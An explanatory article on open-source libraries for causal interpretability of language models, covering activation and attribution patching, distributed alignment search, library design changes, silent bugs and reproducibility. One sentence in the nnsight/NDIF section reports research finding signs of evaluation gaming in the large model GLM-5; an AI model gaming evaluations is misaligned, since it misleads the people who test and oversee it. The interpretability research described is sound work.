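# Shared open-source libraries for causal interpretability experiments on language models

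## What interventions and attributions are, and what a library standardises

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every possible next piece of text. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every number in it, but the numbers are unlabelled, and it is usually unclear how the model arrives at a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a model are responsible for a given behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which a researcher changes a value inside the model as it runs and measures the effect on the output.

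Such experiments need code that can access the model's internals. Several open-source libraries now supply it, including TransformerLens, nnsight, pyvene, Inseq and the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT). They save labour and are meant to let one group rerun another's work. How much a shared library helps with rerunning work depends on what goes into an experiment.

### The parts of a transformer

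Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), and other models split the word differently. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers then refines.

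A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector for that position, called the residual stream. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as the main channel through which layers pass information. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities.

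The values a model computes at a position depend only on that position and earlier ones. If two prompts open with the same words, the model's values for them are identical before the first token that differs, and swapping those values would change nothing. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore start their interventions at that token.

### Changing a value during a run

An activation is an internal value, or array of values, that the model computes while processing an input. A hook is a function that runs when the model reaches a given component and can read or change the activation there. An intervention is a change to an activation, made to see how the output responds.

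The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces an activation with something uninformative, such as zeros or the average activation over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Both methods are imprecise because activations carry many facts at once. While a model processes "The Colosseum is in", for example, its activations encode that the sentence is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation can remove all of these together, so a researcher cannot tell from a worse answer which one mattered.

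Activation patching, sometimes called an interchange intervention, is more selective. The researcher takes the replacement from a second run of the same model, on a prompt that differs in one chosen respect. For example, they might change only the landmark, to the Louvre, or only the language, to Italian.

### A patching experiment in three runs

A standard example pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", with "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the output of one MLP at the last token of the landmark's name encodes which landmark it is.

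1. In the source run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and a hook saves the MLP's output at that token.
2. In the base run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt undisturbed and the researcher records the logits.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but a hook overwrites the MLP's output with the saved one. Everything downstream then computes from the new value.

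The researcher now needs a number, m, for how far the model leans towards one answer. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the result by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

effect = (m_patched − m_base) / (m_source − m_base)

For example, if m is −2 in the base run, 3 in the source run and 1 in the patched run, the patch has moved m by 3 of the 5 units between the base and source runs, so the effect is 0.6. An effect of 0 would mean that the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 would mean that it moved the model's preference all the way to its source-run value. When the two unpatched runs score almost alike, the small denominator makes a modest change look large. To guard against this, Abdelsalam and colleagues repeat their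 analysis without the pairs whose gap falls below a threshold, which is 0.1 logits in the main check.

The metric uses logits because, unlike probabilities, they vary more or less linearly with what components add to the residual stream, though probabilities are easier to read. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability of that answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise both logits equally, for instance because they favour city names in general. However, a patch that merely damages the model can lower the logit of "Rome" and thereby raise m, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

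An effect of 0.6 is evidence about this component on this pair of prompts. It does not mean that the MLP contributes 60% of the total effect, since effects for different components need not add up to 1. A component in a late layer may have a large effect only because it receives what earlier layers computed from the source prompt.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose the model answers "Paris" only if two components both signal the Eiffel Tower. Patching either one from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run doesn't produce "Paris", because the other still signals the Colosseum. Patching either one from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run breaks the answer, which shows that both matter. If either signal were enough on its own, the pattern would reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda describe restoring an answer as a test of whether an activation is sufficient,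 and breaking one as a test of whether it is necessary.

Terms for the two runs also vary between papers. Zhang and Nanda call the source run "clean" and the base run "corrupted". Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, use "base" for the run that supplies the activation, whereas work on interchange interventions uses it for the run that receives the activation.

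### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Each patch tests one component. To find a circuit, a subset of components that together carry out a task, researchers usually test many components, often at many positions. Each test needs its own patched run for every pair of prompts, so a sweep over 1,000 attention heads takes 1,000 patched runs per pair, plus the source and base runs. At a finer grain, a large model may contain billions of candidates, according to *AtP* (2024).

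Attribution patching replaces the sweep with an estimate. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it as a linear approximation to activation patching, in a project begun at the AI company Anthropic. For an activation a, the estimate is

m_patched − m_base ≈ (a_source − a_base) × (gradient of m with respect to a, in the base run)

The gradient is the rate at which m changes as a varies near its base value. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations estimates how much m would change if the researcher made the swap. If a is an array, the calculation multiplies entry by entry and sums the products.

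A single backward pass, the same operation used in training, computes the gradient of m with respect to every activation in the model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a total of two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes are the source run and the base run. The researcher needs the same number of runs regardless of the number of components.

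Suppose the activation in the worked example were a single number, 0.5 in the base run and 2.5 in the source run, with a gradient of 1.2. The estimate would be 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, against a true change of 3. On the normalised scale, that is 0.48 instead of 0.6. The estimate falls short because the method extends a straight line from the base run, while the model's real response curves. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) stress in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that these estimates can be far off.

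Attribution patching is easily confused with feature attribution, an older technique that scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, feature attribution would give each token a score, perhaps high for "Eiffel" and low for "is". Many feature attribution methods also use gradients but, as Cirillo and colleagues observe, they relate input to output without examining the components in between. Attribution patching instead scores internal activations and needs a second prompt for comparison.

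Unlike all of these, a probe only reads activations. It is typically a small classifier trained on saved activations to predict some property, such as whether the landmark is in France. If it succeeds, the activation contains that information, but a researcher needs an intervention to find out whether the model uses it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore treat probes as detectors of correlations, not of causal variables.

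### What a researcher has to specify

To repeat a patching experiment, another group needs to know the model and its version, the component, the token position, the replacement value, the prompts and the metric. A library can partly standardise how each of these is specified.

| Choice | What a library can standardise | What the researcher still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | How to load it and record its exact version | Which model to study |
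| Component | A uniform name for each place where a hook can attach | Whether to patch layers, heads or single neurons |
| Token position | How to split and index the text | Which tokens in the two prompts correspond |
| Replacement value | Ready-made routines for zeros, averages and source-run activations | Which one suits the question, and which texts an average covers |
| Prompts | A format for storing and sharing them | What the pair varies and what it holds constant |
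| Metric | Tested code that computes it | Which answers to compare, and on what scale |

The middle column is mostly mechanics, where an unnoticed mistake, such as using the wrong token position, can ruin an experiment. In a demonstration in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the code copies an activation from position 6 of a prompt about the Colosseum to position 5 of a prompt about the Louvre, because the two names end at different positions. The model then answers "Rome" instead of "Paris". Code that copied from position 5 to position 5 would run without an error but test something else.

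The choices in the right-hand column determine what the experiment investigates, and shared code cannot make them. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Using a second prompt with new names in the same places helps locate where the model represents the names. If the second prompt instead has Mary doing the giving, the experiment traces which name is the indirect object and where it appears in the sentence. Both experiments could use the same model, hooks and metric but highlight different components.

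### Practice before shared libraries

Researchers used to write their own code for reading and changing a model's internal values in each project. Some copied a model's source code and edited it to expose the values they wanted, which Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2023) describe as time-consuming and error-prone, especially across many models. Others attached hooks by hand in PyTorch, a neural network framework. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say these ad hoc conventions produced diverse codebases that may be hard to read. Baukit, a toolkit by David Bau of Northeastern University, reduced this work by letting a researcher name a layer, run the model inside a short block of code, and retrieve or edit the layer's activation.

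*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes Anthropic's internal system of the same name. The system named points inside a model and let researchers attach functions there to read or replace activations, even when the model was too large for one machine. Garcon calls these functions "probes", but they are usually known as hooks. The system took only about 1,000 lines of code, and by December 2021 Anthropic used it for essentially all its interpretability work. The code relied heavily on Anthropic's infrastructure, so other labs could mainly take the design from the description. After leaving Anthropic, Nanda was frustrated with the available open-source tools and wrote TransformerLens. Its documentation, *Transformer Lens*, credits Garcon's interface as the inspiration for the library's core features.

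### Three senses of repeating a result

When a second group "repeats" an experiment, it may be doing one of three quite different things.

A result is reproducible if the same code and data produce it again. For example, a group reproduces the Eiffel Tower result if it downloads the experiment's script, runs it on the same version of the model with the same prompts, and gets 0.6 again. Shared libraries help most directly with reproducibility in this sense.

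A result is replicable if it recurs with a new implementation or new data. Here the second group might write its own patching code from the published description, or try a hundred other landmarks. Writing code from a description can be hard even for a very simple simulation. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) gives the example of a random walk, whose description in prose would commonly omit the starting value and the random-number generator. *Sustainable computational science* (2017) introduces ReScience, a journal that publishes new open-source implementations of earlier computational studies.

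A result is robust if it survives other defensible analytic choices. Zhang and Nanda give an example of one that did not. Earlier experiments on OpenAI's GPT-2 XL disrupted the subject of a factual prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors, and found that restoring MLP activations had the most effect in the early-to-middle layers, with a clear peak around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda swapped in a different subject instead of adding noise, the peak largely disappeared. Across several versions of the test, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping. They favour swapping because noise may push the model into states that do not occur with ordinary text, but they do not dismiss the noise-based results as illusory. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak.

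Other sources define these terms differently. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) reserves "replicability" for tests on independent data. The research handbook The Turing Way counts redoing an analysis in a second programming language as a test of robustness, and notes that a definition from the Association for Computing Machinery swapped the meanings of "reproducible" and "replicable". When a paper calls its findings reproducible, the word may therefore mean anything from a working script to an independent confirmation.

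## How TransformerLens and nnsight reach a model's internals

A hook has to be attached to a specific part of a model, and different model families organize their parts differently. Most researchers get open models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts model weights online and publishes Transformers, a library for running them. In Transformers, GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h` and those of Meta's Llama models are at `model.model.layers`. A script that uses one of these paths will fail on the other model, even where the two models work in much the same way.

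A library can reach a model's internals by rebuilding every model in one common form and loading the published weights into the copy. Researchers can then write experiments the same way for every model, but someone has to reimplement each architecture, and the copy may differ subtly from the original. A library can instead wrap the original code and add access to the internals from outside. This preserves the model's exact behaviour, but the library inherits the original code's inconsistencies and any later changes to it. TransformerLens started out rebuilding models, while nnsight has always wrapped them. Since April 2026, TransformerLens has wrapped them too.

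### The common form in TransformerLens

Neel Nanda originally designed TransformerLens around a single transformer implementation flexible enough to stand in for many GPT-style models. According to the library's *Getting Started* guide, this lets researchers run the same analysis code on another model by changing the name in the loading call, but the code implementing the model can be difficult to read.

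In TransformerLens, each notable activation has a hook with a fixed name. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream as it enters the first layer, and `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` is that layer's attention pattern, the weight each position gives to the others. The function `run_with_cache` runs the model once and returns the logits and a cache of activations stored under these names. In a patching experiment, this one call can save every activation the researcher might want to copy from the source run. The function `run_with_hooks` then performs the patched run.

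The original loader also rewrote the model's weights by default. Before an attention head or MLP reads the residual stream, a normalisation step brings the vector to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. The next operation multiplies the result by its own weights. Folding merges these two multiplications. Suppose the normalised values are (1, −1), the scale is (2, 0.5) and the next weights are (3, 4):

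- Without folding, the scaled values are (2, −0.5), and the output is 2 × 3 + (−0.5) × 4 = 4.
- With folding, the weights become (3 × 2, 4 × 0.5) = (6, 2), and the output is 1 × 6 + (−1) × 2 = 4.

The model's answer is the same in both cases, but a hook placed after the normalisation step reads (2, −0.5) in the first and (1, −1) in the second.

The loader also centred some of the weights. It removed an average from what each component writes to the residual stream. This is harmless in models whose normalisation step subtracts that average anyway. Centring the final weights shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, so the probabilities and the differences between logits don't change.

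Activation patching at the folded step gives the same output with or without folding, because the source and base activations change in the same way, but zero ablation may give different outputs. Suppose the normalisation step also adds a bias of (1, 0) after scaling. Without folding, the next operation receives (3, −0.5) and outputs 7, and zeroing its input reduces the output to 0. Folding moves the bias into the next operation, where it contributes 1 × 3 = 3, so zeroing the activation leaves an output of 3. A paper would describe both experiments the same way, and the folded and unfolded models make identical predictions.

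### Why version 3.0 wraps the original model

Under the old design, contributors had to write each new architecture into the library by hand. Meyer's *TransformerLens 2.0* reported that many people did not know how to add a model, and that ensuring the library's logits matched Hugging Face's was a problem. A general wrapper was already one of the possible solutions. According to Larson's *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026), model support continued to lag behind the field, and any divergence from the Hugging Face version was a potential source of bugs.

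TransformerLens 3.0, released on April 17, 2026, introduced TransformerBridge, which runs the Hugging Face model itself. An adapter maps each architecture's embedding, attention, MLP and normalisation code to a common set of components, then attaches hooks with uniform names. Contributors now write one adapter per architecture instead of a whole implementation, and a test suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the underlying model. The release supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, up from roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0. Larson describes the adapters for Mamba, which does not use attention, as rough proofs of concept. The bridge also could not yet spread a model over several GPUs, which the old loader could do.

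The bridge leaves the published weights unchanged, so folding and centring are now optional. An old script that uses the original loader, `HookedTransformer`, still applies the old processing. If a researcher switches the script to the bridge, the old hook names still work, so the script may run without an error but read different values. In the folding example, it would read (2, −0.5) instead of (1, −1).

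This matters for any script that compares new activations with saved ones or applies a threshold to their size. It also matters for direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the model's final weights to see which tokens' scores it raises. The TransformerLens migration guide recommends calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading the model to restore the old defaults. Larson intends to remove `HookedTransformer` in the next major version, so anyone publishing intermediate values should record the library version and the processing settings.

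### The tracing block in nnsight

nnsight, developed at Northeastern University, wraps any PyTorch model and keeps the original names. A researcher opens a block of code with `model.trace(...)` and reads or changes activations inside it. The Eiffel Tower experiment from the previous section might look like this for GPT-2:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
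mlp = model.transformer.h[6].mlp

with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in"):
    saved = mlp.output[:, source_pos].save()

with model.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
    mlp.output[:, base_pos] = saved
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

The researcher sets `source_pos` and `base_pos` to the position of the last token in each landmark's name. The first block is the source run, and `.save()` keeps the MLP's output after the block ends. The second block is the patched run. To calculate the effect, the researcher also needs the logits from an undisturbed run of each prompt.

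nnsight has changed how it runs such code. In the 2024 version described by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, `.output` returned a placeholder, and each operation on it added a node to an intervention graph. When the block ended, nnsight connected this graph to the model's computation and ran the two together. Researchers could save the graph in JSON, a standard text format, and share it or send it to another machine. The graph could not contain loops, so a researcher could not read an activation at layer 10 and use it to change layer 5 in the same run.

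nnsight 0.5 removed placeholders. NDIF (2025) announced the prerelease that June, promising that any code would run inside the block and that debugging would be easier. In the current release, 0.8.4 of November 2026, the researcher writes interventions in the order they happen, and nnsight runs that code in step with the model. According to NNsight's documentation, the code receives the real activation when the model reaches the relevant component. The block still describes what should happen during a run, but ordinary Python has replaced the graph.

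The syntax has also changed. To set three neurons in a Llama model, the 2024 paper used `mlp.input[0][0]`, while the version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025 used `mlp.input`. To run an archived script, a researcher therefore has to install the library version it was written for or update its syntax.

### Running experiments on NDIF

Adding `remote=True` to a trace sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded on shared GPUs. Northeastern developed NDIF with the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. Many researchers can use the same copy of a model, and their interventions don't alter it for anyone else. Garcon, Anthropic's internal system, had to give each user a separate copy because it ran arbitrary code.

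Anyone who registers for a key can use NDIF for free. NDIF's *Get Started* says all its hosted models are open for public use, and names several sizes of Llama 3.1 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The full list is on a status page. Some models also require permission from their developer, which users obtain through Hugging Face. NDIF cannot provide access to the internals of closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, because their developers do not publish the weights.

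The case for such a service rests partly on a literature survey in the 2025 paper. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 interpretability papers from an existing review and looked up the MMLU score of the largest open model studied in each. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, and guessing earns about 25%. Among the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models scoring below 40%, although much better open models were available for part of that time. Few studied models scoring 70% or more.

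The authors suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the cause. The survey does not rule out a simpler explanation, that researchers choose small models because they are easier to analyze. It stops in 2024 and estimates missing MMLU scores from similar models, so 60.6% is a rough figure for that period. Findings from small models may not apply to larger ones. The UK AI Security Institute cites recent research that found signs of evaluation gaming in GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters, but not in smaller models.

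### A failure that raised no error

A tool that wraps someone else's model code can break when that code changes, a risk that rebuilding the model mostly avoids. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that Hugging Face changed what Llama and Qwen layers return, starting with version 4.54 of Transformers. A layer used to return a tuple (a Python bundle of several items) with the activations first, but now returns the activations directly as a tensor (an array of numbers). Dumas says this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

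Consider a script that zero-ablates a layer's activations at the last token of every prompt:

`output[0][:, -1] = 0`

The activations form a three-dimensional array indexed by prompt, token, and neuron, where a neuron is one entry of a token's vector. In the old version, `output` was a tuple, so `output[0]` retrieved the array and `[:, -1]` selected the activations at the last token of every prompt. In the new version, `output` is the array itself, so `output[0]` selects the first prompt. That leaves only the token and neuron dimensions, so `[:, -1]` selects the last neuron at every token.

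With two prompts of seven tokens and 4,096 neurons per token, the script used to zero 8,192 numbers (2 × 4,096). It now zeroes only seven, all in the first prompt. Python raises no error because both commands are valid. The model's answers would probably barely change, and the researcher might conclude that the layer does little at the last token.

The old TransformerLens ran its own implementation of each model, so a change of this kind in Hugging Face's layers would not have affected its hooks. A library that wraps Hugging Face's models has to account for such changes, and a script that uses such a library should pin the versions of both the library and Transformers.

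Dumas's library, nnterp, adds a layer of uniform names on top of nnsight. `model.layers_output[5]` refers to the output of the same layer in GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and other models, and always gives the tensor, whether the underlying code returns a tuple or not. When a researcher loads a model, nnterp checks that:

- the activations have the expected shapes;
- attention probabilities, if the researcher has enabled access to them, sum to 1;
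- interventions change the output;
- skipping layers does not break the order of computation.

Dumas says these tests caught the Transformers 4.54 problem on the first day. They can't protect a script that bypasses the uniform names and reads `output[0]` directly.

Dumas calls the tests sanity checks and accepts that they may miss subtle bugs. One gap, described in nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*, is that a model may transform attention probabilities after nnterp reads them, so the values a researcher sees may not be the ones the model uses. Renaming components may also cause unusual behaviour. nnterp warns users if nobody has tested it with their installed versions of nnsight and Transformers, and they can then run the tests themselves.

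### How much speed depends on the library

For patching on a single machine, the choice of library usually makes little difference to speed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed one patching task on 32 prompts in four libraries. With Llama-3.1-8B, TransformerLens took 0.332 seconds, nnsight 0.335, pyvene (a library for describing interventions as configurations) 0.348 and baukit 0.352. On the older GPT-2 XL, TransformerLens was nearly three times slower than the others. It also took over three times as long as nnsight to load the Llama model, probably because it converted the weights to its common format. The bridge in TransformerLens 3.0 skips that conversion by default, so the loading result may no longer hold.

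The same study found that running a patch remotely on NDIF was faster than on the researchers' own hardware for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. Sending the experiment over the network adds a roughly constant delay, which matters less as the model grows. NDIF also saves the time it takes to load the weights.

Much larger differences appeared in 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute released vLLM-Lens, which lets users access activations in vLLM, a program that runs language models quickly for many requests at once. The developers of vLLM-Lens generated 1,000 responses with OPT-30B, an older Meta model, while saving one layer's activations for every token.

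| Software | Time relative to vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 times as long |
| nnsight 0.6.3, running on vLLM | 10.6 times as long |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 times as long |

These figures are for generating text while saving activations, whereas the earlier comparison timed short patching runs, so the two results do not conflict. Much of the gap comes from vLLM itself, which the vLLM-Lens developers estimate is around ten times faster than Hugging Face Transformers. They ran the tests on the computing cluster for which they had optimised vLLM-Lens, which may have favoured it, and did not test NDIF. However, they expect vLLM-Lens to have a bigger advantage in audits that apply different operations to different prompts at once.

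nnsight may already have closed the speed gap with vLLM-Lens on one GPU. In a provisional test, a version of nnsight then in development matched vLLM-Lens there but took 1.9 times as long on four GPUs. Unlike nnsight, vLLM-Lens reads and changes only the residual stream, so an experiment on individual attention heads would need extra code or another library.

### Maintainers, funding and users

TransformerLens has had several maintainers since Nanda created it. Joseph Bloom, whom papers credit alongside Nanda as an author of the library, asked software engineer Bryce Meyer to become its main maintainer. Meyer started in April 2024, at first part-time. In the first month, Meyer and other contributors cleared a backlog of proposed code changes, merging about 30 from around 20 people. Software engineer Jonah Larson took over in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back, and finished version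 3.0.

Funding was short-term for at least part of this period. In 2025 Meyer asked for money on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. The request included $10,000 for two months of Meyer's work on TransformerBridge and $3,000 for a junior contributor. The full goal of $30,000 would have supported the library for the rest of the year. Nanda paid for two months, disclosing a conflict of interest as the library's creator. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding until the end of 2025.

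A supporter of the appeal counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. That shows wide adoption, though some projects may no longer be active. Callum McDougall, who develops teaching material for the AI safety training programme ARENA, said the library was invaluable in creating that material.

nnsight has remained with the team at Northeastern. The US National Science Foundation funds both nnsight and NDIF, and Open Philanthropy has supported several of the researchers. ARENA also teaches nnsight, using a tutorial by McDougall. There is less evidence of how many people use it. Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories*, a directory of open-source projects, listed 951 stars for nnsight on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2026, but a star may mean only that someone bookmarked the project.

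## How pyvene, Inseq and LIT record and share an experiment

Researchers using TransformerLens and nnsight write interventions as Python code, so they usually share an experiment as a script. pyvene, from Stanford University, instead stores an intervention as a configuration, a structured list of settings. Inseq, from a team led at the University of Groningen, saves feature attribution scores. The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), from Google Research, runs in a web browser, where users do much of an experiment by selecting and editing examples.

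| Tool | What it can save | What another group can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| pyvene | Which components to change, and what kind of change to make | Apply the same intervention to their own copy of the model |
| Inseq | Scores for how much each token contributed to each output token | Inspect, merge or plot the scores without running the model |
| LIT | Named selections of examples | Return to those examples and repeat the analysis |

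### An intervention as a configuration

Earlier libraries mostly expressed interventions as code. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, instead use a Python dictionary, a set of named settings. This example patches an MLP's output in GPT-2:

```python
config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "layer": 6,
    "component": "mlp_output",
    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention})

patched_gpt2 = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)

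spain = tokenizer("The capital of Spain is", return_tensors="pt")
italy = tokenizer("The capital of Italy is", return_tensors="pt")

result = patched_gpt2(spain, [italy], unit_locations={"sources->base": 3})
```

The configuration specifies the layer, the component and the type of intervention. `VanillaIntervention` replaces one activation with another, while other types add a vector or just collect activations. `IntervenableModel` attaches the hooks, and the last command runs the experiment. A researcher can then save the intervention to a file or upload it to Hugging Face for others to load.

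The code also makes clear which token a position refers to, which the paper describes inconsistently. In a similar example, a comment describes position 3 as the "3rd token". Python counts from zero, so the positions are "The" (0), "capital" (1), "of" (2), "Spain" (3) and "is" (4), which makes position 3 the fourth token. Elsewhere the paper calls position 3 the fourth token. It also describes position 1 as the second token in one example and the first in another.

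*Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024), the library's tutorial, repeats the "third token" description but includes a check showing that position 3 is the fourth token. One version of an experiment uses pyvene's position 3 to zero an activation. Another multiplies the activations by an array of ones with zeros at index 3, the fourth entry, and produces matching outputs.

A reader who followed the comment literally would patch "of". The Spain and Italy prompts are identical up to that point, so the patch would have no effect, and the reader might conclude that the layer carries no information about the country.

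### What the configuration leaves out

The token position is in the command that runs the model, not in the configuration. The configuration printed in the tutorial shows that the intervention applies to one token position, but not which one. It also omits:

- the base and source prompts;
- the metric;
- the versions of pyvene, PyTorch and Transformers;
- the replacement values, for which it prints only the word "PLACEHOLDER".

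Whoever loads the configuration must also supply the model. Wu acknowledges that they also need the source data and suggests uploading it to Hugging Face separately. The library accepts any Python function as an intervention, but according to the tutorial, saving and loading are guaranteed only for pyvene's own intervention types.

A saved configuration therefore makes the intervention easier to reuse, but reproducing a result still requires the script and data.

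### Combining interventions

A configuration can contain several interventions. In parallel mode, pyvene applies them all to the same base run. Wu and colleagues use the base prompt "The capital of Spain is" and the source prompts "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". They copy the residual stream at "language" from the first source run and at "Italy" from the second. They hope GPT-2 will combine the two and name the language of Italy.

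In serial mode, pyvene patches one source run into the other, then patches the result into the base run. For example, it copies the activation at "language" into the Italy prompt at layer 3, then copies the last-token activation from that altered run into the Spain prompt at layer 10.

In the tutorial, "Italian" is the fourth most likely next token in both modes, after "the", "a" and "not". Its probability is 3.4% in parallel mode and 3.6% in serial mode. The tutorial doesn't give the probability of "Italian" in the undisturbed base run, so the examples demonstrate the two modes, but readers can learn little about GPT-2 from them.

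pyvene can also intervene on recurrent networks, which use the same component again at every time step. An ordinary hook would run each time, so pyvene keeps count and acts only at the chosen step. The same mechanism lets a researcher intervene at a particular step while a language model generates text.

### Learning what to swap

A model may spread one piece of information, such as a person's gender, across many neurons that also carry other information. Swapping a whole activation would then change the other information too, while swapping a single neuron would change only part of the information about gender. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which part of the activation to swap.

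In the simplest case, DAS learns a single direction r, a vector of length 1. If b is the base activation and s is the source activation, the new activation is

b + (r·s − r·b) r

The dot product r·s measures how far the source activation extends along r, and r·b does the same for the base activation. DAS replaces the base activation's value along r with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged.

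Suppose b is (2, 1), s is (7, 1) and r is (0.6, 0.8). Then r·b is 2 and r·s is 5, so DAS adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to b and produces (3.8, 3.4). Ordinary patching would produce (7, 1).

To find r, the researcher supplies pairs of prompts and the answer the model should give after the swap. For the Spain and Italy prompts, that answer is "Rome". Training adjusts r to make that answer more likely, while the model's weights stay fixed.

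pyvene saves what it has learned along with the configuration, so another group can test the same direction without training a new one. This is useful because retraining may give a different result. According to Stanford NLP's *Releases*, version 0.1.2 removed the orthogonal initialisation for DAS, which changed where training starts.

### Factual recall and gender in pyvene

Wu and colleagues first used pyvene to repeat an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The code adds noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", then restores activations from a run without noise and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. Zhang and Nanda later re-examined the noise-based work that included this experiment.

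It does this for every combination of seven tokens and 48 layers, separately for whole layers, MLPs and attention, which makes 1,008 patched runs (7 × 48 × 3). For MLPs and attention, each run restores a window of about ten neighbouring layers.

The main experiment takes about 20 lines of code, and Wu and colleagues report that it fully reproduces the original figure. This is a replication because they wrote a new implementation, but it covers one prompt and keeps the noise, so it can't show whether the pattern holds under the change that Zhang and Nanda tested.

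The code printed in the paper also has gaps. It doesn't set the amount of noise, which presumably comes from a default in pyvene. One function returns a single value where the main loop expects two, so readers will probably need the online notebook to run the code.

The second study looked for where Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, represents gender. The model should continue prompts like "John walked because" with "he" and prompts like "Sarah walked because" with "she". Wu and colleagues used 47 typically male names and 10 typically female ones, and the model always chose the expected pronoun.

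Wu and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer and token position to predict the pronoun, and used DAS at the same sites to find a direction that would switch it. They scored DAS by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the intended answer. The probe reached 100% accuracy almost everywhere, but DAS succeeded at far fewer sites. They conclude that a probe can succeed on activations that play no causal role in the task.

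The contrast is consistent with the general argument against relying on probes, but this probe had an easy task. Pythia-6.9B's activations have 4,096 entries, more than enough for a linear probe to memorise labels for 57 names. Wu and colleagues do not mention testing it on names outside its training data. DAS was also limited to one direction, so it could have missed sites where gender is encoded in several.

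### Attribution for generated text

Inseq addresses a different problem, feature attribution for models that generate text. A classifier makes one prediction, so attribution gives each input token one score, but a text generator makes a prediction for every token it writes, and each prediction can depend on what it has already written.

With *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), the model first generates its output, or the researcher supplies the text. Inseq then goes through the output one token at a time, scoring how much each input token and, optionally, each earlier output token contributed to it. The result is a table with a row for each token that could have contributed and a column for each output token.

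For example, a translation model turned "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", with "zijn" (his) instead of "haar" (her). In the column for "zijn", "her" scored 0.21 and "teacher" only 0.03. "Leraar", which means a male teacher, scored 0.13. Sarti and colleagues suggest the model may have a strong prior preference for masculine forms.

These scores do not directly show why the model preferred "his" to "her". Contrastive attribution, which Yin and Neubig introduced in 2022, asks that question. An ordinary gradient method measures how the probability of the chosen token responds to each input. The contrastive version measures how the difference between two probabilities responds:

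score for input x = gradient of [p(chosen token) − p(alternative)] with respect to x

*Inseq: An Interpretability Toolkit for Sequence Generation Models* gives an example in which GPT-2 continues "The manager went home because" with "he" instead of "she". An input that raises the probabilities of both words equally adds nothing to the score, as with the logit difference.

### Saving and merging scores

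Gradient methods score every entry in each token's vector, often thousands per token. Inseq merges these into one score per token, and can then merge the scores for the fragments of a word or for all the words in a sentence. It can also subtract one table of scores from another.

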